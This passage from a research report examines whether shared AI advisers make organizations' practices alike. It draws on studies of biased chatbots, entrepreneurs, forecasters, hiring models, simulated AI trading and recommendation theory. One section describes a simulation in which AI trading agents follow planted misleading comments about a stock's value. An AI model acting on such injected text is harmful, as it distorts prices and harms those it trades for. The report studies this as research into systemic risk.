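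Participants shifted their budgets toward the chatbot's political bias even when their own party leaned the other way. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and gave veterans 5.5 points more. Republicans who talked to the liberal version raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. About 54% of the people who got a biased version recognized the bias, but their budgets seem to have shifted about as much as those of the people who didn't. The sample may have been too small to reveal a difference.

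These shifts are sizable for a conversation of about five messages. But the budgets were hypothetical, the participants were not officials, and the researchers measured only the immediate effect. They had also told the chatbot to push in one direction, and an ordinary model with a milder slant would probably move people less.

People whose party disagreed with the chatbot shifted the most. If one slanted adviser moves its opponents more than its supporters, the two parties' budgets end up closer together, like the cities that moved halfway toward 40%. However, Fisher and colleagues tested whether the average shifted, not whether the spread narrowed.

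### The same suggestions, different changes

Business owners have more reason to be careful, because bad advice costs them money. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs. About half, chosen at random, got an AI assistant that they could message on WhatsApp, and the others got a standard business guide. The businesses ranged from poultry farms to fast-food stalls, and the typical owner had been running theirs for a year. The assistant, which ran on GPT-4, answered each question with three to five suggestions, and the owners decided which to try.

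Access to the assistant had no clear effect on average revenue and profit (an estimated gain of 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16). But owners whose businesses had been doing worse than the median did nearly 10% worse with the assistant. Those above the median may have done about 15% better, although the evidence for that gain is weaker.

The 2024 working paper suggested that the struggling owners asked about harder problems. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, instead reports that both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice but acted on different parts of it. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, every owner got some generic suggestions, such as lowering prices, and some tailored to the business.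 The weaker businesses were more likely to follow the generic ones, which often cut into their margins.

Owners described what they had changed, and Otis and colleagues searched those descriptions for signs of discounts, free offers or advertising. The percentages below are approximate because they adjust for how much each owner wrote.

| Owners reporting discounts or advertising | Business guide | AI assistant |
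|---|---|---|
| Weaker businesses | 41% | 53% |
| Stronger businesses | 55% | 50% |

The assistant narrowed the gap between the two groups on this measure from 14 points to about 3. Within the weaker group, though, two owners picked at random were about as likely to match with the assistant (50%) as with the guide (52%), because the share of owners using the practice went from a little under half to a little over half.

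When they had the assistant, the stronger businesses also used about 21% more rare words, such as "headphones" and "rabbit", to describe their changes, but the weaker ones did not. One owner reported turning to solar power during blackouts after asking the assistant about alternatives. Rare words are a crude sign of variety, but they suggest that one adviser can make some users more distinctive while leading others to the same standard remedies.

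Part of the variety came from the assistant, which made roughly 6,900 suggestions. Only about 1.5% of them were for loyalty programs, which it recommended under at least five names. A hospital that asks for one triage rule and gets one answer has fewer options.

The owners seem to have used the assistant's answers. When the assistant used a word in its answers to an owner, that word had about a 3% chance of appearing in the owner's description of changes. The chance was about 0.2% for a word that appeared in neither the owner's questions nor the assistant's answers. Some of this overlap may come from words like "customers", which appear in almost any text about business.

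The experiment could not show what happens when most businesses in a market use the same assistant. The owners lived all over Kenya, so few of them competed with each other. Otis and colleagues note that widespread use might make firms' practices more alike, which could lead to price competition and lower profits, or it might spread good practices to everyone.

### Better stories, less variety

Doshi and Hauser's 2024 experiment, described in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025), measured how much people's work varied. Some participants could get plot ideas from an AI model before writing a story, and others could not. Raters judged the stories written with AI ideas more creative, but those stories were also more similar to each other, which no writer could have noticed from their own story alone. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026)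 adds that the least creative writers gained the most, and that writers anchored on the model's ideas.

Later experiments had similar results. In studies that *One Tool, One Taste?* reviews, Padmakumar and He found less varied content when people wrote with a model trained to follow instructions, and Anderson and colleagues found that ChatGPT users had less distinct ideas than people who used another creativity tool. *One Tool, One Taste?* also reports its own finding of a similar trade-off in vibe coding, where people create software by describing what they want to an AI model. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites Moon, Green and Kushlev, who found that essays by people added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as essays by GPT-4. Because GPT-4 wrote those essays itself, this result is evidence that a model's output is uniform but doesn't show that its users become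 more alike.

Whether AI makes people's work more similar may depend on the setting. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a review that pools earlier experiments, concludes that people working with AI tend to produce more similar work "in some settings". *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) notes that researchers have tried only a few combinations of AI systems, tasks and users, and have mainly shown that variety can fall.

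Organizational practices also differ from stories. A writer starts from a blank page and wants to be original. A hospital mostly wants a rule that works, and its existing staff, equipment and rules limit what it can adopt. Those limits could preserve variety among organizations that is lost among writers. Organizations may also be willing to give up some novelty. *One Tool, One Taste?* describes a public contest for solutions in which people working without AI produced more novel entries, but AI-assisted entries scored higher on feasibility and value.

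Chess provides evidence from a system in everyday use. Riedl and Bogert (2024), as reported in *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), studied 52,000 players who used AI tools to analyze their games. The feedback improved their play, but the variety of strategies across the platform fell as players converged on similar opening moves. A chess opening is more like an organizational practice than a story is, because players use it repeatedly and see the results. But a strong opening is strong for almost any player, so suiting local conditions matters much less in chess than in a hospital.

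### Forecasters before and after ChatGPT

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for the influence of AI on Metaculus, a website that combines people's estimates of the probability of future events into a crowd forecast. Spiro first asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 questions whose answers were already known. The error of each forecast was the probability the model gave minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, or 0.78 without the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro compares this with a typical figure of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and concludes that the three models act like "a single oracle with noise".

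That conclusion is too strong, because this measure gives high correlations even for unrelated forecasts. Suppose half of the events happen, and two people who know nothing each flip a coin to choose between 30% and 70%. Both of their errors are negative whenever an event happens and positive whenever it doesn't. Their forecasts are independent, but the correlation between their errors is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04), or about 0.86. The models may well share mistakes, but a fair comparison with people would require human errors calculated the same way on the same questions.

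In the second part of the study, Spiro tested whether the crowd absorbed the models' views. For 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch on November 30, 2022, Spiro compared the last crowd forecast before November 1 with the first one after February 1, 2023. Following the same questions over time avoids confusing the effect of AI with a change in what Metaculus asked about.

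The crowd's forecasts did tend to move toward the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20. But as news comes in, a good crowd moves toward the truth, and the models' forecasts are often closer to the truth too. Spiro therefore estimated two pulls at once:

change in crowd forecast = constant + b₁ × (outcome − old crowd forecast) + b₂ × (model forecast − old crowd forecast).

The estimated pull toward the truth, b₁, was 0.061, and the pull toward the models, b₂, was 0.023, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.36). Suppose the crowd gave an event a 40% chance, the models gave it 70%, and it happened. The pull toward the truth would raise the crowd's forecast by 3.7 percentage points (0.061 × 60), and the pull toward the models would raise it by 0.7 (0.023 × 30).

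The study could easily have missed a small effect. If the true pull were 0.023, a study of this size would detect it only 23% of the time. By the standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting it would take about 1,300 questions, more than the roughly 500 Spiro suggests. The result does count against a large effect. The 95% confidence interval for b₂ runs from −0.027 to 0.073, so the crowd probably closed no more than about 7% of its distance from the models.

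Such influence is also hard to find on Metaculus. The crowd's Brier score (the average squared error of its forecasts, where lower is better) was 0.084, and the best model's was 0.161, so these forecasters had little reason to defer to AI. Even if some copied a chatbot, the median forecast might barely move. The "after" forecasts date from only about two months after ChatGPT's launch, when few people had built it into their work. The models Spiro used to measure the pull did not exist yet. Managers who consult a much better model in 2026, on a subject they know less well, might behave very differently.

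A crowd forecast doesn't show whether individual forecasters grew more alike. If half of a crowd says 20% and half says 60%, and everyone then moves to 40%, the midpoint is still 40% but the disagreement has disappeared.

Spiro also compared the crowd's average errors with the models' across five topics, such as technology and health. Before ChatGPT, the two were already strongly correlated (0.87), which suggests that the models learned biases that people already had. The correlation for later questions was −0.28, but with five topics and only 60 later questions, the change could easily be due to chance. Spiro worries that if models do share people's biases, they will confirm mistakes that a colleague might have challenged.

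### One vendor and 156 employers

Employers who receive thousands of applications have a stronger reason to defer to an algorithm, because nobody can read them all. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* covers 4 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks. Models built by one vendor, pymetrics, used the results to recommend an average of 58% of the applicants for each position.

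Among the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4%, or about 21 people, got no recommendation at all. If each position independently turned down 42% of applicants, only about 1 in 6,000 people who applied to ten would be turned down by all of them. Among the 35,712 people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, compared with 3% by the same calculation. The 10% figure is more reliable than the 4% figure because it covers many more people.

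Part of the explanation is that pymetrics reused each applicant's game results for 330 days, so one bad session could count against someone many times. Some applicants may also have been unsuitable. For comparison, the researchers analyzed an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large companies, and the companies' rejections looked independent of one another. But the economists had designed the résumés to be about equally appealing, so their experiment can't show how often separate employers reject the same weak candidate. Sarah Bana, a researcher on the pymetrics study, told Smith that the study contains no causal evidence.

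The models also differed considerably. When pymetrics ran 939 applicants through 495 of its models, even the applicant with the fewest recommendations got 52.

These employers used pymetrics to judge individuals rather than to get advice on hiring policy. The company trained each client's model on at least 50 of that client's own employees, so different firms' models could favor different traits. The data don't cover how these firms hired before they became clients, so they can't be used to tell whether the firms' hiring became more alike. The researchers also couldn't check whether firms followed the models, because they had the recommendations but not the final hiring decisions. They assumed that firms rejected nearly everyone the models did not recommend.

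### What a study of convergence would need

*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (Liang, 2026) uses the frequency of certain words to estimate how much of a large collection of text AI has written or altered. In reviews of papers submitted to one machine-learning conference in 2024, "meticulous" was almost 35 times as common as before. Liang found AI-assisted text in corporate press releases, job postings and United Nations press releases, but no significant rise in reviews for the *Nature* family of journals. These findings show that institutions use AI to write, but a press office may have a model polish its announcements without ever asking it which practices to adopt.

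None of the studies in this section compared how similar organizations' practices were before and after they began taking AI advice. Researchers could take a first look with the Kenyan data by testing whether the changes made by owners with the assistant resemble each other more than the changes made by owners with the guide.

A fuller study could start by recording how each of 200 hospitals handles 40 decisions, such as whether nurses may order blood tests when patients arrive. Researchers would also check a sample of patient records, because Ontario's surgical checklists showed that a form can spread without changing what staff do. Then, every six months, a lottery would choose another 50 hospitals to receive an AI adviser, until all of them had it. At the same intervals, researchers who did not know which hospitals had the adviser would record the 40 decisions again.

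To measure whether hospitals follow the advice, the researchers would also put the waiting hospitals' questions to the adviser but withhold the answers. If 30% of the hospitals that receive a recommendation adopt the practice, but so do 20% of the waiting hospitals that would have received the same recommendation, the advice accounts for only 10 percentage points of adoption. Without the waiting hospitals for comparison, researchers might attribute all 30 points to the advice.

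To measure whether hospitals grow alike, the researchers would count how many of the 40 decisions match in each pair of hospitals. The results after a year might look like this:

| Pairs of hospitals | Matching decisions at the start | Matching decisions after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Both have the adviser | 60% | 72% |
| Neither has the adviser | 60% | 65% |

The five-point rise among waiting hospitals might come from a new national guideline, which would leave about seven points attributable to the adviser. With 100 hospitals in each group, there would be 4,950 pairs per group, but the pairs would not be independent because each hospital belongs to 99 of them. To account for this, the researchers could redraw the lottery thousands of times on a computer and count how often chance alone produced a gap of seven points.

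They should also decide in advance which practices ought to differ between hospitals, so that they can tell better care from poor local fit.

The hardest part would be keeping the waiting hospitals away from AI, since any manager can open ChatGPT. If many did, the adviser's effect would look smaller than it is. The researchers could avoid this problem by giving every hospital an adviser and choosing by lottery which company's model the adviser runs on. If hospitals with the same model grew more alike than hospitals with different models, the shared model would be the likely cause. If hospitals grew equally alike whether or not they shared a model, either the models gave much the same advice or something else was changing all the hospitals.

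## Simulated markets and the view of financial supervisors

Hospitals that share an AI adviser may not fail together, even if they do become more alike. To find out, researchers would have to follow many organizations through a common shock. The closest substitutes so far are simulated markets in which real AI models make the decisions. Researchers can choose the shock and watch whether the group recovers, so these studies are relevant to the last two links of the chain. But the models in them trade or buy on someone's behalf, whereas staff can reject an adviser's recommendation.

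### Errors that do not average out

If thousands of traders use models that make unrelated mistakes, some will buy too much and others too little, and the price will hardly move. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' trading choices are unrelated. They gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied in the gap between a stock's price and its true value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' opinions.

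For each model, Ross and colleagues estimated how its orders usually responded to the gap. They called the rest of each order the residual. If a model usually buys 10 shares when a stock is $20 too cheap, but buys 13 in one such scenario, the residual is 3. They then calculated how strongly the residuals were correlated in each of the 21 pairs of models. Pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated residuals, while having the same developer made no detectable difference.

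Write s² for the variance of one agent's residual, r for the average correlation between two agents' residuals, and N for the number of agents. The variance of the summed residuals follows the same pattern as the earlier formula for hospital failures, and dividing it by N² gives

variance of the average residual = (1 − r)s²/N + rs².

As N grows, the first term shrinks toward zero but the second stays the same, so adding agents cannot lower the variance below a floor of rs². Ross and colleagues estimated a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010, which implies an r of about 0.48. The table uses these two estimates.

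| Number of agents | Variance of the average residual | If residuals were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.0155 | 0.0105 |
| 8 | 0.0114 | 0.0026 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |

Hospital failures have the same kind of floor. In the earlier example with an r of 0.3, the standard deviation stays at about 12% of the hospitals, whether there are 100 or 1,000. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) derive a similar floor for the average loss in the worst cases. Both are economists in the US Federal Reserve System, writing in a personal capacity. One of their examples is a group of clinical-triage agents, and all their numbers are illustrative.

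Correlated residuals are not necessarily shared mistakes, because several models may sensibly buy more of a stock that analysts have good reasons to like. The link with capability is also less certain than 21 pairs might suggest, because each model appears in six of them. Part of the link may arise because weaker models answer more erratically, which would lower their correlation with any other model.

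Ross and colleagues conclude that using models from more companies would not address the main cause of the correlation. Their evidence is thin. They list eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them include only three pairs from the same company. Kim and colleagues compared far more models and found that models from the same company agreed more often when they were wrong.

### Agreement on a true signal and on a false one

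Ross and colleagues also simulated a market for a single stock. Its true value starts at 100, jumps to 120 about a third of the way through the run and falls to 90 about two-thirds through. AI agents trade alongside noise traders, who buy and sell at random. In each round, the agents see the price, their own cash and shares, and an imperfect estimate of the true value. The price rises when agents and noise traders together try to buy more shares than they try to sell, and falls when they try to sell more.

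The more noise traders the researchers replaced with AI agents, the closer the price stayed to the true value. When all the traders were AI agents, the price's average distance from the true value, called the tracking error, ranged from about 1.3 with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite to 2.1 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Sonnet was the most capable of the three models tested, but it traded the most cautiously, so prices took longer to adjust. Agents with an estimate of the true value would be expected to keep the price closer to it than traders who act at random. But the agents in each test also ran on the same model and responded alike, which in this market helped keep the price accurate.

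In another version, every agent received eight comments in each round, all saying that the estimate of the true value was 25% to 30% too high and that the agent should trade on a lower figure. Suppose the true value jumps to 120 while the price is still 100. An agent that trusts the estimate of 120 will buy, but an agent that lowers it by 25%, to 90, will sell. If every agent sells, the price moves further from the true value.

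With the misleading comments, the tracking error rose as AI agents replaced noise traders. It was five to seven times as high with only AI agents in the market as with only noise traders. When the agents received a mix of positive and negative comments, all their orders pushed the price toward the true value. With the misleading comments, only 68% did for the Gemini model, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet.

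Agreement therefore helped when the shared information was right and did harm when it was wrong. The effect of shared advice on practices should likewise depend on whether the evidence behind it is sound.

The experiment tested agents that followed a false instruction, and the results may differ when models make their own mistakes. All the AI agents in each market used the same model, so the experiment does not show that shared models are worse than varied ones. Different models might have failed together too if they had read the same false comments.

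Ross and colleagues' own theory suggests that they would. It divides the residual into a part that users of the same model share, a part that all agents share because they face the same conditions, and a part unique to each agent. Mixing models reduces only the first part. In the simulation, the second part came mainly from the agents' starting positions, because agents that start with the same cash and shares reach their limits at about the same time. Hospitals that all keep the same small stock of oxygen could have a similar problem, whichever adviser they use.

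### When every shipper wants the same truck

*When Shippers Become Algorithms* describes a simulated market in which 50 AI agents each arranged one truckload a day for 30 days, choosing from 20 trucking companies. Each agent ranked three companies, and the load went to the first with room for it. Companies that had to turn loads away raised their prices, so popular companies became more expensive.

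On the first day, the three most popular companies received an average of 79% of first choices. Agents running on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had the same favorite when they chose from the same set of companies. By the end of the month, the top three companies' share had fallen to 42%, on a measure that gives more weight to recent days. Random choice would have given about 18%.

The favorite lost customers because it filled up and became expensive. In one run, its price reached the maximum allowed within 13 days, and its share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12%. When prices responded more slowly, the favorite's decline took longer but ended at about the same level. Limited capacity was therefore the main reason demand spread out, and prices affected how quickly it happened. The shippers paid for this correction, because the average price nearly doubled over the month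 and their gains from trade fell by half.

The market's rules mattered more than the mix of models. When the agents could see how much room each company had left, concentration fell by about a third and shippers' gains doubled. Splitting the agents among the three developers' models had no clear effect, but the study had only five runs and could have missed a modest one. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* treats the agreement on the first day as an upper bound, because all the agents used the same prompt template and real firms would design their agents differently.

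Any number of hospitals can adopt the same triage rule, so no capacity limit would push some of them toward other rules. But scarcity can limit how many hospitals adopt a practice that relies on supplies. If an adviser told every hospital to switch to the same sedative, for example, the supplier might run out, and some hospitals would have to use another one.

### Rewards for being different

Organizations might also avoid a popular practice because they gain by being different. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested whether people and AI models respond to such an incentive. They asked 301 people and 16 language models 12 open-ended questions, such as naming a city or a color. Some only had to give a valid answer, some could earn a reward by matching another player's answer, and some could earn one by giving a different answer. The people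 could win a dollar, while the models were only told they would receive a reward.

The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

| | No reward for matching or differing | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of the same model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

When payoffs rewarded difference, agreement between copies of the same model fell by more than half, but it remained far higher than agreement between people. This corrects the description in the freight study, which reported that models stay as similar as before under such payoffs.

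Two copies of a model can understand that they should give different answers and still give the same one. For example, each may decide to name an obscure city and then think of the same one. Copies that always gave the same response to the same prompt would match every time, however well they understood the task. Ballestero and colleagues found that models matched less often when told to list many valid answers and choose one at random, but still more often than people did.

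Models also varied widely around these averages. Copies of Google's Gemma 3 matched 93% of the time when they should have differed, while copies of DeepSeek-R1 matched only 11%. Without Gemma, the average for copies would be 23% instead of 27%. Models that reason step by step before answering were also better at giving different answers when they should.

Using different models cut agreement from 27% to 9% in this game but made no clear difference in the freight market. This may be because no city is the best one to name, so small differences between models can lead to different choices, while a trucking company that is both cheap and reliable stands out whichever model is used. Choosing a triage rule is probably more like choosing a trucking company, because models can draw on published reasons for preferring one rule.

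Language models do not always behave alike in financial settings either. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) compared them with Q-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error. The Q-learning algorithms coordinated well but were prone to behavior resembling a bank run, in which investors pull out because they expect others to. The language models were less prone to runs, but their behavior varied and was hard to predict.

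### What supervisors fear and what they have observed

*Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), by the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, describes two ways AI could cause many firms to lose money together. If many banks build on the same flawed model or data, they could all underestimate the same risks and lend too cheaply, as banks did before 2008. If many traders use similar models, they could hold similar investments and sell them at the same time in a crisis, driving prices down further.

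As in Haldane and May's account of banks, each firm can manage its own risks well and still add to a collective problem. But the committee also describes ways AI could make markets safer. Fewer firms might be unprepared when prices fall if they use data better, and investment managers could tailor portfolios more closely to each client, which might make holdings less alike.

Scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board also list the widespread use of similar models among the features of AI that could worsen financial risks, though they rank it below the difficulty of monitoring AI and the dependence on a few providers (ESRB, 2025). Sarah Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in her speech *Agents of change* that AI agents could amplify market swings if they respond in similar ways to the same triggers. She suggested that markets might need something like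 a circuit breaker to halt trading if faulty models caused a collapse.

These statements all concern what could happen, and supervisors' reports on current use are more reassuring. In 2025 the Bank of England judged that autonomous AI trading models did not yet appear to be widely used. Breeden said in June 2026 that trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though this could change quickly. The Bank of England also expects risks to grow, potentially rapidly, as firms expand their use of advanced AI (*Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026).

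Supervisors might not notice correlated behavior if it were already happening. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, surveyed its members for *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) and received 28 responses. Many of the authorities collected data on which firms used AI, but few collected data on whether AI was making market participants act alike. The FSB also found that financial firms apparently made limited use of generative AI in critical functions.

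Some evidence comes from real markets. Ross and colleagues point to the flash crash of 2010, in which algorithms that followed similar rules helped briefly erase nearly $1 trillion in market value. Those algorithms were not language models, but Ballestero and colleagues cite field evidence from Cao and colleagues that access to generative AI has produced algorithmic monoculture in cryptocurrency markets. They also cite a bargaining study in which Imas and colleagues found no sign that using AI made interactions more alike.

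Central banks have begun to run their own tests. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the Bank of England is using simulations to study whether AI agents might herd and amplify a sell-off. In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organization owned by central banks, launched a related project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's launch announcement, *Project Logos* (2026), contains no results yet. It describes plans to compare portfolio managers that run on language models with ones that follow fixed rules, and to look for conditions that make their decisions more or less correlated.

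### From traders to hospitals and councils

Traders who make the same mistake make each other's situation worse. In Ross and colleagues' simulation, every order changes the price, and every agent sees the new price before its next order. Hospitals that share a bad triage rule mostly don't affect each other like this, so the mistake has fewer ways to grow.

Speed could also make a shared mistake either more or less harmful. An AI trader can sell within seconds, before anyone has checked its reasoning. A hospital may take months to adopt a triage rule, and if others adopted it earlier, their results could serve as a warning. But hospitals may also take months to abandon a bad rule, while a market can recover within minutes.

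Markets also reward people who correct a mistake. A trader who realizes that a stock priced at 90 is worth 120 can profit by buying it, which pushes the price up for everyone. A nurse who notices a flaw in a triage rule can fix it in one hospital, but that does not change the rule in the other 99. The simulated traders were also shown an estimate of the right answer, which the nurse does not have.

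Some public bodies do affect each other through markets. If the same adviser tells 100 town councils to buy their winter road salt in October, the councils will compete for it, and the supplier may run out before all of them can buy it. This resembles the freight market much more than a shared triage rule does. Ross and colleagues suggest another case, in which hospitals use AI to claim higher payments and insurers use AI to refuse them. They did not simulate it, and they call it an open question whether their results apply outside finance.

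The formula for the risk floor applies to any group, but each group has its own value of r. The 0.48 figure is for models' orders in invented trading scenarios, not hospital failures. If 100 hospitals each had a 5% chance of failing, the standard deviation of the number of failures would be about 15 with an r of 0.48 and about 5 with an r of 0.05. Researchers would have to measure failures at real hospitals to learn which value is closer to the truth.

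## Ways of recommending that preserve diversity

An AI adviser does not have to recommend the same practice to everyone. Its developer, or a ministry or trade association that buys it for many organizations, could make it ask more questions, offer several options or spread its users across different practices. The organizations could also change how they adopt what it recommends. Most of the evidence for these measures comes from theorems, simulations and tests of models, and none of the studies measured whether organizations failed together less often.

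### Local questions and a menu of options

An adviser could start by asking about local conditions. In the emergency department example, one question about overnight laboratory staff would distinguish Hospital A, which gains from door tests, from Hospital B, which loses from them. The two hospitals would then get different advice, which breaks the first link in the chain. This kind of variety improves performance because the advice suits each hospital better.

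The questions help only if the answers change the advice. In the study of AI strategy advice, models chose the same fashionable strategies "regardless of context", according to NYU Stern, so a developer would first need to test whether the answers make a difference.

The adviser could instead offer a menu and leave the choice to the organization. In Almirall and Tucci's simulations, this preserved more variety than copying the leaders did. Filtering the menu by how well each practice had worked elsewhere did not help. Choosing from a filtered menu raised firms' average score by 0.0200 more than random changes of the same size did, compared with 0.0210 for an unfiltered menu and 0.0226 for one drawn from randomly chosen firms. For a menu to help, the options need to differ in how well they fit a given firm, and someone at the firm has to be able to judge the fit, though a small clinic may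 have nobody who can.

Users may also overlook alternatives unless the adviser displays them. In an experiment on creative work, *Exploration vs. Fixation* (2025) found that people examined more distinct ideas with a system that displayed a range of them than with ChatGPT, although they could have asked ChatGPT for more. Even a displayed list adds no variety if every hospital picks the first option.

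### Sixty water utilities and two methods

When two practices are almost equally good and local conditions favor neither, the adviser can recommend one to some organizations and the other to the rest. It then needs a rule for how many should get each. One rule is to choose the split with the highest average success rate after subtracting a penalty for concentration.

Suppose 60 water utilities are choosing between two methods of finding leaks, A and B. A utility succeeds if it meets its leakage target for the year. The adviser estimates the success rate at 0.62 with A and 0.58 with B. If it considers each utility separately, it recommends A to all 60.

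Now suppose that it maximizes average success minus L times the sum of the squared shares. If A's share of the utilities is a, the adviser maximizes

0.62a + 0.58(1 − a) − L[a² + (1 − a)²].

The sum of squared shares is 1 if everyone uses the same method and 0.5 if the utilities split evenly. The expression peaks where its slope, 0.04 − L(4a − 2), is zero, so

a = 1/2 + 0.04/(4L), capped at 1.

| L | Utilities using A | Utilities using B | Expected successes lost |
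|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 or less | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 42 | 18 | 0.72 |
| 0.10 | 36 | 24 | 0.96 |
| Very large | 30 | 30 | 1.20 |

Somebody has to choose L, which sets how much average success the utilities should give up for variety. An L of 0.05 means that going from complete uniformity to an even split is worth losing up to 2.5 percentage points of average success.

With that L, A's share is 70%, or 42 utilities. The other 18 each give up 0.04 expected successes a year, for a total of 0.72. If all 60 used A, the expected total would be 37.2. In return, if A has a hidden flaw, such as sensors that stop working in a hard freeze, the flaw affects 42 utilities instead of 60, and the other 18 still have a working method that the rest can copy.

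If each method has a 5% chance of such a failure in any year, the expected number of utilities hit per year is 3 with or without the split. But if the two methods fail independently, the split lowers the chance that all 60 utilities are hit in the same year from 5% to 0.25%. If both methods use the same sensors, the split does not protect against a sensor failure, so the penalty should treat methods with a common weak part as a single method.

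The utilities also begin to learn B's true success rate, if someone collects the results and reports them back. With 18 utilities, the standard error of the estimate after one year is about 12 percentage points, which is small enough to notice if the true rate is 30% or 90%. Reliably telling 58% from 62% would take about 2,400 yearly results for each method, but there is little to gain from ranking methods that close.

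Local information lets the adviser split its recommendations with a much smaller loss of successes. Suppose A's advantage varies evenly among the utilities, from 12 percentage points better than B to 4 points worse. Fifteen utilities would then do better with B. To reach 18, the adviser needs to recommend B to only three more, and if it picks those that lose least, the expected loss is about 0.01 successes instead of 0.72.

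*The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) found that the routes suggested by different navigation services overlapped by 68% to 97%, so using different apps would not spread drivers out much. The closest real-world test of deliberately spreading recommendations is a Google Research trial in ten large US cities, in which Google Maps steered some trips away from congested road segments and onto alternatives with similar travel times. The researchers switched the rerouting on and off on alternating days for six months. Speeds on the targeted segments rose by a median of around 2%.

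The traffic trial shows that a widely used adviser can spread its users across nearly equal options without making them much worse off. But drivers benefit immediately when others take a different road, whereas the water utilities would pay a small cost every year for protection against a rare event. The trial provides no evidence about that kind of protection.

### Persuading someone to try the other option

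A utility that wants the best result for itself has little reason to accept B. *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024) explains that people prefer to avoid the downsides of exploring and benefit from other people's exploration. Economists have studied how an adviser can get self-interested users to explore without paying them, by controlling what they know.

Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014) proved in *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"* that an adviser should reveal only part of what it knows. To illustrate their model, suppose that method A's true score is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 80, and method B's anywhere from 20 to 80, so the averages are 60 and 50. Utilities choose one at a time, and one use of a method reveals its score. Each utility knows its place in line but sees only the adviser's recommendation.

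The first utility chooses A. If the adviser publishes nothing, every later utility chooses A too. If the adviser publishes the result, the second utility tries B only if A scored below 50, which has a 25% chance of happening. If A scored 55, for example, no utility ever tries B, although B has a 42% chance of being better.

Instead, the adviser can keep A's score private and recommend B to the second utility whenever A scored below 60. The utility can infer from that recommendation only that A scored between 40 and 60. A's expected score is then 50, the same as B's, so the utility has no reason to refuse. This doubles the chance that it tries B, from 25% to 50%.

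The adviser can get the third utility to try B at higher scores for A, because a recommendation of B might now mean that the second utility tried B and found it better. The cutoff rises to about 70 for the third utility and 78 for the fourth. By the fifth, the adviser can get someone to try B whatever A scored, and from then on it recommends the better method to everyone. No more than four utilities end up with the worse method, whether there are 60 in line or 6,000. Kremer and colleagues proved that such a limit exists in general.

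If A were certain to score at least 50, the scheme would fail, because no recommendation could make B look better than A. Real results are also noisy, and Kremer and colleagues have a version for that case that performs nearly as well as possible.

Che and Hörner (2018), in *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning*, studied how often an adviser can recommend something unproven before users stop believing its recommendations. Suppose that 40 of 100 new practices work, and that an organization should adopt one only if it has at least a 50% chance of working. The adviser's own tests confirm 10 of the 40 and never confirm a practice that doesn't work. That leaves 90 unconfirmed practices, of which 30 work.

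Suppose the adviser recommends the confirmed practices to everyone and each unconfirmed practice to a random third of organizations. Each organization then receives about 40 recommendations, 10 of them confirmed. Of the 40, 20 work, which is just enough to make the advice worth following. If the adviser instead recommends each unconfirmed practice to half of the organizations, only 25 of 55 recommendations work. That is too few, so organizations would ignore all the advice, including the 10 confirmed practices.

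An adviser can explore more if it tests practices better. If its tests confirmed 20 of the 40 working practices, it could recommend the unconfirmed ones to half of the organizations. In this example, exploring has a net benefit only if more organizations arrive later than took part in the first round. Che and Hörner found that when learning continues over a longer period, the adviser should start with very few unproven recommendations, gradually make more, and stop if no good news arrives.

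These results are theorems that assume users reason carefully and know the adviser's policy. The first scheme also requires that users not share information with each other, which is unlikely among water utilities whose managers attend the same conferences. Bahar, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2015), in *Economic Recommendation Systems*, showed that the scheme can fail when users observe each other, and worked out how much observation a modified scheme can tolerate. With 10,000 users, their condition allows nearly all of them to observe about 40 others each, as long as no more than about six users observe more.

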